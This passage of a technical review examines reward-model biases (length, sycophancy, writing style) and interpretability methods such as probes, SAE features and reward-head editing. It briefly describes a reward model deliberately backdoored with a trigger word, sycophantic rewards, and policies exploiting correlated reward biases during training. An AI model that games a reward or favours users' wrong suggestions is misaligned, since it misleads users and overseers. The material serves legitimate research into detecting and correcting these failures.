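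All of that increase came from DeBERTa, which rose from 32.8% to 36.4%. The other four models averaged 69.4% both before and after. Their length correlations were already at most 0.03, so there was little to correct. The tests used new prompts, but the probes came from the same dataset and the same language model's responses, so the tests did not include an unseen response type. Fein and colleagues say they fitted a new probe for AlpacaEval because the choice of dataset matters for open-ended text.

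The AlpacaEval test also shows why the correlation between reward and length should be measured within each prompt. An earlier correction by Huang and colleagues estimates how reward varies with length across all prompts together and subtracts that trend. It reduced the correlation across the pooled responses from 0.316 to 0.037, but the average size of the correlation within prompts was 0.116, slightly higher than with no correction. A correction that lowers the pooled correlation may therefore not improve best-of-N selection, which compares responses to a single prompt.

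### Why sycophancy and writing style resisted removal

A reward model is sycophantic here if it gives an answer a higher reward because the user suggested it. Fein and colleagues took questions that each reward model answered correctly without a suggestion, and added a user's wrong suggestion to the prompt. The models then preferred the wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. Next, the researchers fitted a probe to responses that agreed or disagreed with the user, and removed the probe's direction.

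The removal reduced the Qwen3 8B model's helpful agreement along with its harmful agreement. On one dataset, its agreement with wrong suggestions fell from 37% to 16%, but its agreement with correct suggestions on questions it would otherwise have got wrong also fell, from 57% to 17%. On multiple-choice maths, the AllenAI model's agreement with wrong suggestions rose from 76% to 89%, and its agreement with correct ones fell from 96% to 28%.

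The projection formula explains why this is hard to avoid. If p represents agreement, a response that repeats the user's answer has about the same component along p whether the user is right or wrong, so removing p changes both rewards by about the same amount. Correcting for sycophancy would require a direction that represents agreement with a mistake. The researchers looked for one by training a linear classifier to distinguish the two kinds of agreement from the activation vector. Its AUC was between 0.49 and 0.77, where 0.5 is guessing, while a classifier for long and short answers reached 0.84 to 1.00. The comparison is not quite fair because distinguishing the two kinds of agreement requires knowing the correct answer, but a correction for sycophancy would require that too.

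To measure sensitivity to writing style, the researchers used ten language models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. For each response they calculated

Δs_m = s_m − median of s over the other nine models

where s_m is the log-probability per byte that language model m gives the response. If Qwen2.5 7B gives a response −0.5 per byte and the median of the others is −0.6, then Δs is +0.1, and the response is more typical of Qwen2.5 7B than of the rest. They then correlated Δs with the rewards of 4,800 responses from 24 language models.

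The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, but some were much larger. All five reward models tended to give higher rewards to text typical of Qwen2.5 7B, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. Preferences inherited from pretraining don't explain this by themselves, because the smallest Skywork model is built on Qwen3 0.6B, yet its rewards had a correlation of −0.05 with that model's style. Quality may explain part of the pattern, since the calculation doesn't control for it and text to which Qwen2.5 7B assigns high probability may be better on average.

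Fein and colleagues argue that removing a single direction cannot eliminate style sensitivity, because style is mixed with content and its effect depends on the prompt. Their evidence is less direct than for sycophancy, because it comes from the correlations and a classifier rather than from rewards measured after a removal. The classifier's results are also mixed. Its AUC started lower than for length in most models (0.66 to 0.85), but removing one direction brought it down to between 0.53 and 0.62, about as far as for length.

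A developer who knows how length and hedging affect a reward model's scores still doesn't know how a new language model's style will affect them. Results for older language models are a poor guide, because even the sign of a style's correlation with reward can differ between reward models. The style of Llama 2 7B had a correlation of −0.21 with the Llama-based Skywork model's rewards and +0.16 with DeBERTa's. Outsiders also can't calculate Δs for a model whose developer doesn't release its probabilities. They would have to score some of its responses and compare them with responses of similar quality from other models.

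### Features that react to changes in wording

Unlike the probes above, which start from a named property, *Preference Instability in Reward Models* starts from failures and looks for SAE features that change when a reward model reverses a correct preference. The paper produces these reversals in three ways. The first has GPT-4o paraphrase the words to which the reward is most sensitive, in up to 15 rounds. The second adds a warning to the better response and an endorsement to the worse one. The third uses a reward model that other researchers trained on deliberately corrupted data, so that a trigger word in the prompt reverses its preferences.

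On HH-RLHF pairs that the reward models had ranked correctly, paraphrasing reversed 31% to 53% of preferences, depending on the model. The added phrases reversed 27% to 76%, and the trigger reversed 92.5% in the corrupted model. The study assumes that all of these changes preserve meaning, so people would keep their original preference. That is reasonable for a paraphrase but more doubtful for a response that now ends by calling itself misleading, since a reader might be right to trust it less.

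The researchers measure each feature's average strength in the two responses of a pair and take the absolute difference. They call a feature unstable if the mean of this difference changes by more than a threshold E between the original and altered pairs. For example, a feature whose mean difference is 0.2 in the original pairs and 1.5 in the altered ones is unstable for any E below 1.3. Like SAFER's contrast score, this definition doesn't use the reward.

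A small classifier that used the features recognised paraphrased HH-RLHF pairs with 92% to 95% accuracy, compared with 51% to 56% for one that used the ordinary activation vector.

The researchers then tried two ways to restore the correct preferences. Feature steering takes the 200 features whose average strength rises most in altered text and sets them close to zero. Residual correction leaves the network unchanged and adds a learned weighted sum of the normalised feature strengths to the reward. The researchers trained these weights to restore the order of altered pairs while adding as little as possible to the rewards of the originals. The test contains only pairs whose order the alteration had reversed, so accuracy on the altered versions starts at 0%.

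For the Llama-based Skywork model on HH-RLHF, residual correction restored 81% of the preferences that the added phrases had reversed, but only 21% of those that paraphrasing had reversed. Steering restored 25% and 30%, respectively. In the corrupted model, steering restored 95% of the preferences that the trigger had reversed, compared with 21% for residual correction.

Steering also reduced accuracy on RewardBench 2, from 87% to about 81% in the Skywork Llama model and from 83% to 58–60% in a Skywork model built on Qwen3 4B. The loss was nearly the same whichever alteration the researchers had used to choose the features. Much of it may therefore come from discarding the SAE's reconstruction error, as the ablations in *SteerRM* also did. Residual correction kept accuracy within about 1.5 percentage points of the original in both models.

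Steering randomly chosen features as a control shows when the choice of features mattered. In the corrupted model, steering 200 random features restored 14% of trigger reversals, compared with 95% for the selected features. For added phrases, random features restored 27% and selected features 50%. For paraphrases, the selected features did about as well as random ones (35.4% against 34.8%), which is a reason to doubt that the method had found the features responsible for those failures.

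The researchers also tested alterations they had not used to find the features. They wrote new warnings and endorsements with different vocabulary, and had Claude, rather than GPT-4o, write paraphrases. They ran these tests only on the Llama-based Skywork reward model and the HH-RLHF dataset.

| Alteration | Altered pairs recognised | Restored by steering | Restored by residual correction |
|---|---|---|---|
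| Original phrases | 93.9% | 25.2% | 81.3% |
| New phrases | 83.1% | 30.7% | 68.7% |
| Paraphrases by GPT-4o | 94.6% | 29.5% | 20.5% |
| Paraphrases by Claude | 72.5% | 17.8% | 17.8% |

Residual correction transferred well to the new phrases, so it does not depend only on the original wording. Recognition fell sharply for Claude's paraphrases, which suggests that the classifier had partly learned GPT-4o's way of rewriting. The researchers tested new alterations only from families they had already used, and left entirely new families to later work. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* claims in its conference abstract that the methods generalise to tasks beyond the data used to calibrate them. The main evidence is the RewardBench 2 accuracy, which shows that residual correction does little harm on other tasks, but not that it fixes new failures there.

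### Editing the reward head

In *HARVE*, Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) edited the reward heads of eight reward models and tested them on new families of failure. They also built RewardHackBench, a set of 1,203 pairs in which one response is good and the other has a fault that a reward model might overlook. Of these, 784 concern law, policy and compliance. Lawyers drafted or revised the questions and good responses, and GPT-5 mini rewrote each good response to include one fault, such as an invented court case or a missing part of a legal test. The two versions have almost the same average length. The other 419 pairs come from an existing benchmark and contain off-topic answers and polished answers with errors.

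The original reward models chose the good response in 68% to 84% of the test pairs. In some legal pairs, the faulty response omits appropriate qualifications such as "likely" and "generally". The smallest Skywork model, which appears in both studies, chose the qualified answer in 71% of these pairs. Yet in Fein and colleagues' hedging experiment, it preferred the direct answer to one with "I'm not entirely sure" at least 97% of the time on questions whose correct answers it could identify. The rule "hedging lowers the reward" would therefore predict the wrong winner in most of these legal pairs. The model seems to score an admission of ignorance differently from an accurate qualification, though people might call both "hedging".

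To edit a reward head, Liu and colleagues find the three or four kinds of legal fault on which the model does worst. For each kind, they keep the training pairs that it ranks wrongly and average the difference between the faulty and good responses' activation vectors. This gives one direction per fault, from as few as 3 pairs and about 9 on average. If P is the matrix that projects a vector onto the space these directions span, the new head is

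w_new = w_r − α P w_r

This method extends the head-editing form of probe removal to several directions. It multiplies the head's weight on each direction by (1 − α), where α is the strength of the edit, so α = 1 removes the direction's effect on the reward and a larger α reverses it. The researchers chose strengths from 1.10 to 2.50 for the eight models. At α = 2.5, a change along a direction that used to add 1.0 to the reward subtracts 1.5. The edited model therefore penalises the pattern, including in good responses that share it.

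The averages below, calculated from the published results for each model, show how much of the improvement reached other kinds of response.

| Test | Original head | Edited head |
|---|---|---|
| Legal faults used for the edit | 62.3% | 86.2% |
| Off-topic answers | 66.8% | 72.5% |
| Polished answers with errors | 79.8% | 78.7% |
| RM-Bench, hard comparisons | 56.4% | 61.7% |

The first row covers new test pairs with the faults chosen for the edit, and accuracy there rose by 24 points. Fine-tuning on the legal training pairs mixed with ordinary preference data raised the same figure only to 69.6%. The middle rows cover faults that played no part in the edit, and accuracy rose by only 6 points on off-topic answers and fell by 1 point on polished ones. Across all the faults not chosen for the edit, including legal ones, five models improved and three got worse. The RM-Bench result is not fully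 independent, because the researchers considered RM-Bench scores when they chose α. About half of the average gain on RM-Bench comes from a single model, RM-Mistral-7B.

Liu and colleagues also divided each fault direction into a style part, based on the difference between long and short good responses, and a remainder. Removing only the style part lowered accuracy on the targeted faults by 0.8 points, removing only the remainder raised it by 5.3, and removing the full direction raised it by 16.7. They conclude that the failures come from directions that interact, but a linear head can produce this pattern without any interaction between features. Removing a direction v changes the margin by −(w_r · v)(v · Δh), where Δh is the difference between the two activation vectors. If v is the sum of two parts, expanding this product gives cross terms that are absent when either part is removed alone.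 Accuracy also changes only when the higher-scoring response in a pair changes, so two margin changes that are each too small to reverse a pair can reverse it together.

### Removing a bias and predicting the whole score

A removal that works on every available test set may still fail once a policy trains against the corrected reward. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) describe cases where correcting one bias leads the policy to exploit a correlated one. In one experiment, a length penalty during reinforcement learning shortened the policy's responses as intended, but the policy became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions. Lamparth and colleagues also prove that a successful correction, a substitution and an overcorrection can give identical results on a fixed test set, even when the true reward is known. Tests on fixed responses, including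 all those above, therefore cannot rule out substitution, though the proof does not establish how often these outcomes are indistinguishable.

There is also a gap between showing that a removal transfers and predicting a score. For a final-layer direction p and a linear head, the reward splits into two parts:

r = (w_r · p)(p · h) + r_rest

Full removal deletes the first part. If it has the expected effect on a new kind of response, p still tracks the named property there. The removal gives no information about r_rest, which may decide most comparisons. On AlpacaEval, for example, the correlation between length and reward within a prompt was about 0.10, so length accounted for about 1% of the variation in reward. Knowing the exact effect of length would therefore barely help predict which of the 64 responses the reward model would choose.

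Researchers could test whether the known directions predict the whole score by adding up the directions' contributions to the margin of each new pair and predicting the winner before calculating the rewards. This would need no further training, since the probes and reward heads already exist. The three removal studies instead measured how the rewards changed after an edit, mostly by checking them against correct answers. They show that some biases can be reduced on new text, but not how often the known directions would have predicted the original reward model's choice.

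## Recognising when a feature account fails on unseen responses

A feature account that predicts scores well on familiar responses can still fail on a new kind of response, for at least four reasons. Researchers can look for signs of each in a small sample of the new responses.

| What goes wrong on the new responses | Sign that researchers can measure |
|---|---|
| No feature represents a property that affects the score | The part of the reward that comes from reconstruction error grows |
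| A feature is active on text outside its label, or inactive on text that fits the label | The label predicts the feature's activity poorly |
| Features that used to occur separately now occur together | Ablating them together has a different effect from the sum of the separate ablations |
| An ablation or patch creates activations that no text produces | The altered activations lie far from ordinary ones |

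Most of the evidence on these failures comes from ordinary language models or artificial data, and only a little from reward models.

### Properties the dictionary lacks

A property that has no feature in the dictionary can still affect the score through the reconstruction error e, which contributes the term w_r · e. If this term varies more on the new responses than on familiar ones, the dictionary probably lacks a feature for something the reward head uses.

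In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a loss of this kind in a language model, Gemma 2 9B. They trained classifiers to recognise prompts in which the user intends harm, using 4,046 prompts, some of them disguised with jailbreaks (additions meant to get past a model's refusals). The 3,850 test prompts came from other datasets and used other jailbreaks. Some were harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

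A linear probe for harmful intent on the full activation vector was almost perfect on both familiar and new prompts. A probe on about 20 SAE features did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on new ones. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. A linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction was also significantly worse on new prompts than one on the original vector, so the SAE had discarded information about harmful intent.

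A small reconstruction error doesn't show that the features are right. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) tested four SAE designs on artificial activation vectors built from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time and some active far more often than others. Each design explained 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, nearly all of them among the most common. The fourth, TopK, which SARM uses, recovered 43%. When wrong directions reconstruct a vector accurately, their contributions still add up to nearly the right reward, so the error term stays small even though the labels are likely to describe properties that the network doesn't use.

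The directions an SAE finds also depend on how researchers scale the vectors. Xiao and Wilson (2026), in *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, measured the average cosine similarity between learned and true directions in artificial data. Undoing the scaling of a network's output layer before training raised the similarity from 0.51 to 0.91 for one kind of data and lowered it from 0.84 to 0.48 for another. A prediction that changes when researchers refit the SAE with different scaling is therefore hard to trust.

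### Labels that stop fitting

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest test of SAE features on shifted text, using the language models Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page. For each task, they trained a classifier on the SAE features whose average strength differed most between the two classes. They then asked whether adding this classifier would help someone who already had five ordinary methods and chose between methods by their validation performance. That person would have picked the SAE classifier for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance would have fallen slightly. The SAE classifier didn't help with scarce data, unbalanced classes or noisy labels either.

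For eight tasks, the researchers also changed the test text, for example by translating it or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. The SAE classifier often did worse on the changed text than logistic regression on the activation vector. They first suspected that the classifier relied on irrelevant features, so they had OpenAI's o1 rank the features by relevance. Keeping only the most relevant feature raised the AUC by 0.02 and 0.05 on two tasks, far less than the changed text had lowered it.

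The drop is easier to understand from a single feature, labelled "mentions of living rooms". It detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on French translations. When the researchers had the phrase translated into 15 languages, the feature was strongest on the English version and completely inactive on the French one. The label was accurate for the passages it was based on, but anyone who used it to predict the feature's strength in a French response would have been wrong. Other labels were wrong from the start. One feature that identified Italian places with an AUC of 0.99 was labelled "names of researchers and scientific authors".

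*Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, from August 2026, shows how a whole group of features can suggest the wrong label. The researchers fitted an SAE to the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, a language model, on high-reward and low-reward reasoning texts, hoping to find features of good reasoning. They did not use activations from a reward model.

The silhouette score measures how well the features separate the two groups. It is near 1 when each text lies close to its own group and near 0 when the groups overlap. With all 16,384 features, the score was 0.005. Selecting the features that best distinguished the groups and projecting them onto a map raised it to 0.79, but the same texts were used to choose and test the features. An SAE trained on ordinary text reached only 0.02 after a similar selection.

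Much of the separation seems to reflect whether a solution was complete. A boxed final answer appeared in 99% of the high-reward texts and 69% of the low-reward ones, and the median lengths were 1,211 and 453 words. A classifier that used only the length, whether the reasoning section was closed and whether there was a box had an AUC of 0.70, though that figure is uncertain (±0.20). Other differences in vocabulary may explain the rest, since a classifier based on words still reached 0.83 after the researchers removed digits and terms related to the answer's form.

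Testing Zhang and colleagues' maths feature on a sound derivation that stops before the final answer would show whether "good reasoning" or "finished solution" is the better label.

### Combinations that earlier text never contained

The sum of two features' effects can be wrong for a response that has both, even if researchers measured each effect correctly on responses without the other feature. A toy network from *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows how. It has three hidden units, each of which outputs zero unless its input is positive, and the score is the sum of their outputs.

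Suppose the network's first two inputs represent two properties of a response. The score is 0 with neither property, 0.25 with only the first and 0.5 with only the second, so adding the effects predicts 0.75 for a response with both. With the published weights, the network gives 2.0. The first two units contribute 0.5 each and the third contributes 1.0. The third unit was inactive on every earlier example, so ablating features on those examples could not have revealed its contribution.

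Researchers can count which pairs of features are active together on new responses but rarely were before, and limit the joint ablations to those pairs. SARM avoids part of the problem because it has no layers after the features and just adds their contributions. But its TopK rule keeps only the 192 strongest features, so it can set a familiar feature to zero when a response has many stronger ones.

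### Interventions outside the normal range

Ablation and patching can also mislead when they create an activation vector that the network never produces from text. Later layers may then process it in a way unrelated to how the network scores real responses.

Grant and colleagues show that this is hard to avoid. Suppose ordinary activations fill a circle of radius r around their average. One response's activation is at (r, 0) and another's is at (0, r). Copying the second coordinate of the second activation into the first gives (r, r), which is outside the circle because it is 1.41r from the centre. The same thing eventually happens with any convex shape except a box aligned with the axes. They also tested three common kinds of intervention in Llama-type language models, including replacing a vector with its SAE reconstruction. In each case, the altered vectors differed more from natural ones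 than two natural samples differed from each other.

They measured this mainly by the earth mover's distance, the least total movement that turns one cloud of points into another. Nadaf's library for reward models uses the Mahalanobis distance instead, which can be computed for a single vector:

D = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ))

Here a is the altered activation vector, μ is the average of ordinary activations, and Σ is their covariance matrix. The covariance matrix records how much each entry varies and how the entries vary together, so D is large when a combination of entries is unusual, even if each entry is ordinary by itself.

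For example, if vectors have two entries, each with average 0 and standard deviation 1, and the correlation between the entries is 0.9, then D² = (x² − 1.8xy + y²) / 0.19. Suppose one response has the vector (1, 1) and another has (−1, −1). Both have D = 1.03. Copying the first entry of (1, 1) into (−1, −1) gives (1, −1), which is the same ordinary distance from the average as the other two but has D = 4.47. If the activations are normally distributed, about 1 in 22,000 vectors has a D that large or larger.

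The cut-off has to suit the number of entries in each vector. Nadaf's library flags vectors with D above 2 by default. But the average of D² over ordinary activations equals the number of entries, so D is typically about 64 in a layer with 4,096 entries, and by this formula a cut-off of 2 flags nearly every vector. *In-Distribution Steering* (2025), a study of language models, first reduces the vectors to the directions in which they vary most, then sets the cut-off at the 95th percentile of ordinary distances. The reduction also makes Σ easier to estimate, since an estimate from fewer sample vectors than entries cannot be inverted. However, the discarded directions might affect the reward, so researchers should check them separately.

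When a vector is flagged, Nadaf's library labels the divergence harmless if the patch changes the reward by less than a tenth of the original margin, and pernicious otherwise. It marks a run as unreliable if more than 30% of the components are pernicious. If the cut-off flags everything, a sound run would be marked unreliable when 20 of 64 blocks had real effects above a tenth of the margin. A small effect doesn't guarantee that a divergence is harmless, either. In an extended version of their toy network, Grant and colleagues found an intervention that left the output unchanged in one context and changed it in another.

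A result can be correct even when the changed activations are far from ordinary ones, because the direction of the change may not affect later layers. If only a linear reward head follows, the calculated change in reward is exact however unusual the vector is. The check matters most for large changes in earlier layers, such as the fivefold strengthening of a refusal feature in SAFER.

The same distance can identify unfamiliar responses when nobody has intervened. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) applies it to a special design of reward model, trained to keep only the information relevant to preferences. Responses that exploited the reward model consistently stood out from the starting policy's responses. *TrustMix* (2026), which studies other kinds of network, reports that averaging the distance over several layers gives a better signal than using the last layer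 alone. A large distance is a reason to distrust a predicted score, but it doesn't show whether the prediction is too high or too low.

### Random dictionaries and SAE benchmarks

Researchers often judge an SAE by how accurately it rebuilds activations, how well its feature labels predict the features' activity, and how cleanly its features edit a network's output. Korznikov and colleagues tested whether good results on these measures require meaningful features. They trained SAEs on the language models Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, starting each SAE's directions at random and requiring every direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.

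These restricted SAEs did nearly as well as normal ones. One explained 79% of the variance, against 85% for its normal version. For another, labels predicted with 88% accuracy whether a feature was active, against 90% for the normal version. The restricted SAEs also worked about as well for editing facts, for instance making the model place Paris in Japan without changing the language it assigns to Parisians.

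A cosine similarity of 0.8 leaves room for learning, since 36% of each direction's squared length can still change. With fully fixed random directions, the explained variance fell to 58% and the editing score from about 0.73 to around 0.6. But even these SAEs could match normal ones at recognising a concept, such as a profession or a news topic, with a single feature. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to chance matches in a large dictionary. They present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs themselves.

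The reward models SARM and SparseRM also kept most of their accuracy, SARM with an encoder that started from random weights and SparseRM with randomly chosen directions.

The benchmarks for comparing SAEs also have problems. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, used language models and artificial data to examine six evaluations from SAEBench, the standard suite. One evaluation trains a classifier on biased examples, such as a set in which every doctor is male, then removes the features linked to gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. *SteerRM* did something similar with formatting in reward models. But when Chanin removed 500 features, the score fell as the SAE received more training, which would mean that an untrained SAE is better. A second evaluation based on removing features had the same fault.

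Chanin also trained four similar SAEs, each with three random seeds. Only 7 of 34 measures reliably distinguished the four SAEs, and four of those seven measure only reconstruction. The most reliable of the other evaluations uses Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 tasks. A good benchmark score for a public dictionary is therefore weak evidence that its features will predict a reward model's scores, particularly if the benchmark score comes from a removal test.

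### The case for SAEs as a source of hypotheses

Smith and colleagues gave SAE research a lower priority after these results, but they still find SAEs useful for debugging. They quickly found from SAE features that the harmful and harmless prompts in their training data differed in formatting, such as whether a prompt ended in a bracket. They corrected this before the main comparison. They acknowledge that this correction may have helped the linear probes, which might otherwise have learned the formatting. They also expect SAEs to remain useful for exploring unexplained failures and for suggesting hypotheses about labelled text.

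Kantamneni and colleagues had a similar success with a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. One feature's predictions often differed from the labels, and many of the sentences it flagged really were ungrammatical. The majority label from three language models differed from the dataset's label on 25% of 1,000 sentences. On those sentences, the single feature was much more accurate than logistic regression, but logistic regression had also pointed to the labelling errors.

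The forum post *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* describes a recurring pattern in which promising results for SAEs disappeared once the researchers found a strong baseline. For example, an SAE classifier that used each feature's highest strength over the whole text was the best method on 19.6% of tasks, but on only 8.7% when compared with an improved baseline that also used the whole text.

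An imperfect feature can still supply a hypothesis, because a hypothesis only has to suggest a useful experiment. For example, Movva and colleagues swapped the refusal labels in LMArena and retrained. Their result would have been just as valid if the idea had come from reading the data instead of from an SAE feature.

### Inferring from language models to reward models

Features tied to one language and dictionaries that miss rare properties probably occur in reward models too, since reward models usually start as language models. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* found a related weakness in a reward model, where the SAE-based classifier recognised Claude's paraphrases much less reliably than GPT-4o's.

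The failure rates don't apply to reward prediction, though. Smith and colleagues asked whether SAE features contain enough information to recognise harmful intent, but predicting a reward only requires the information the reward head uses. If a dictionary loses the information about harmful intent, its predictions will be wrong for a reward model that penalises harmful intent but may be unaffected for one that ignores it.

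Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so researchers have to rely on indirect measures of an SAE's quality. Reward models allow a more direct check, because researchers can add up the features' contributions and compare the sum with the actual reward. This tests whether the SAE's dictionary is complete enough to account for the score, but not whether its labels are right.

### Checks before trusting a predicted score

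Suppose a developer uses a feature account to predict that poems will score 0.8 higher than equally good prose. Most of the checks need some sample pairs of the new type. The developer should keep these separate from the pairs used later to test the prediction.

A reader should first check how much the reconstruction error adds to the margin in the sample pairs. If this contribution is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 0.5, it will reverse a true feature margin of 0.8 in about 5% of pairs, or in about 21% if the standard deviation is 1.0.

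The developer should also show that the label predicts the feature's strength on the sample, including poems with unusual wording or in another language. If a text classifier or a few visible properties, such as length and a finished ending, predict the scores equally well, the label adds nothing. Randomly chosen features of similar strength, or an SAE with random directions, should do clearly worse than the features in the account.

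If the 0.8 comes from ablations, the reader needs to know which responses the developer used, whether joint ablations gave the same total, and how far the altered activations lay from ordinary ones, judged against a cut-off taken from real text in the same layer. The reader also needs to know which network the developer measured. A result from the base language model, or from another training run on the same pairs, is a reason to test the poems on this reward model but can't replace that test.
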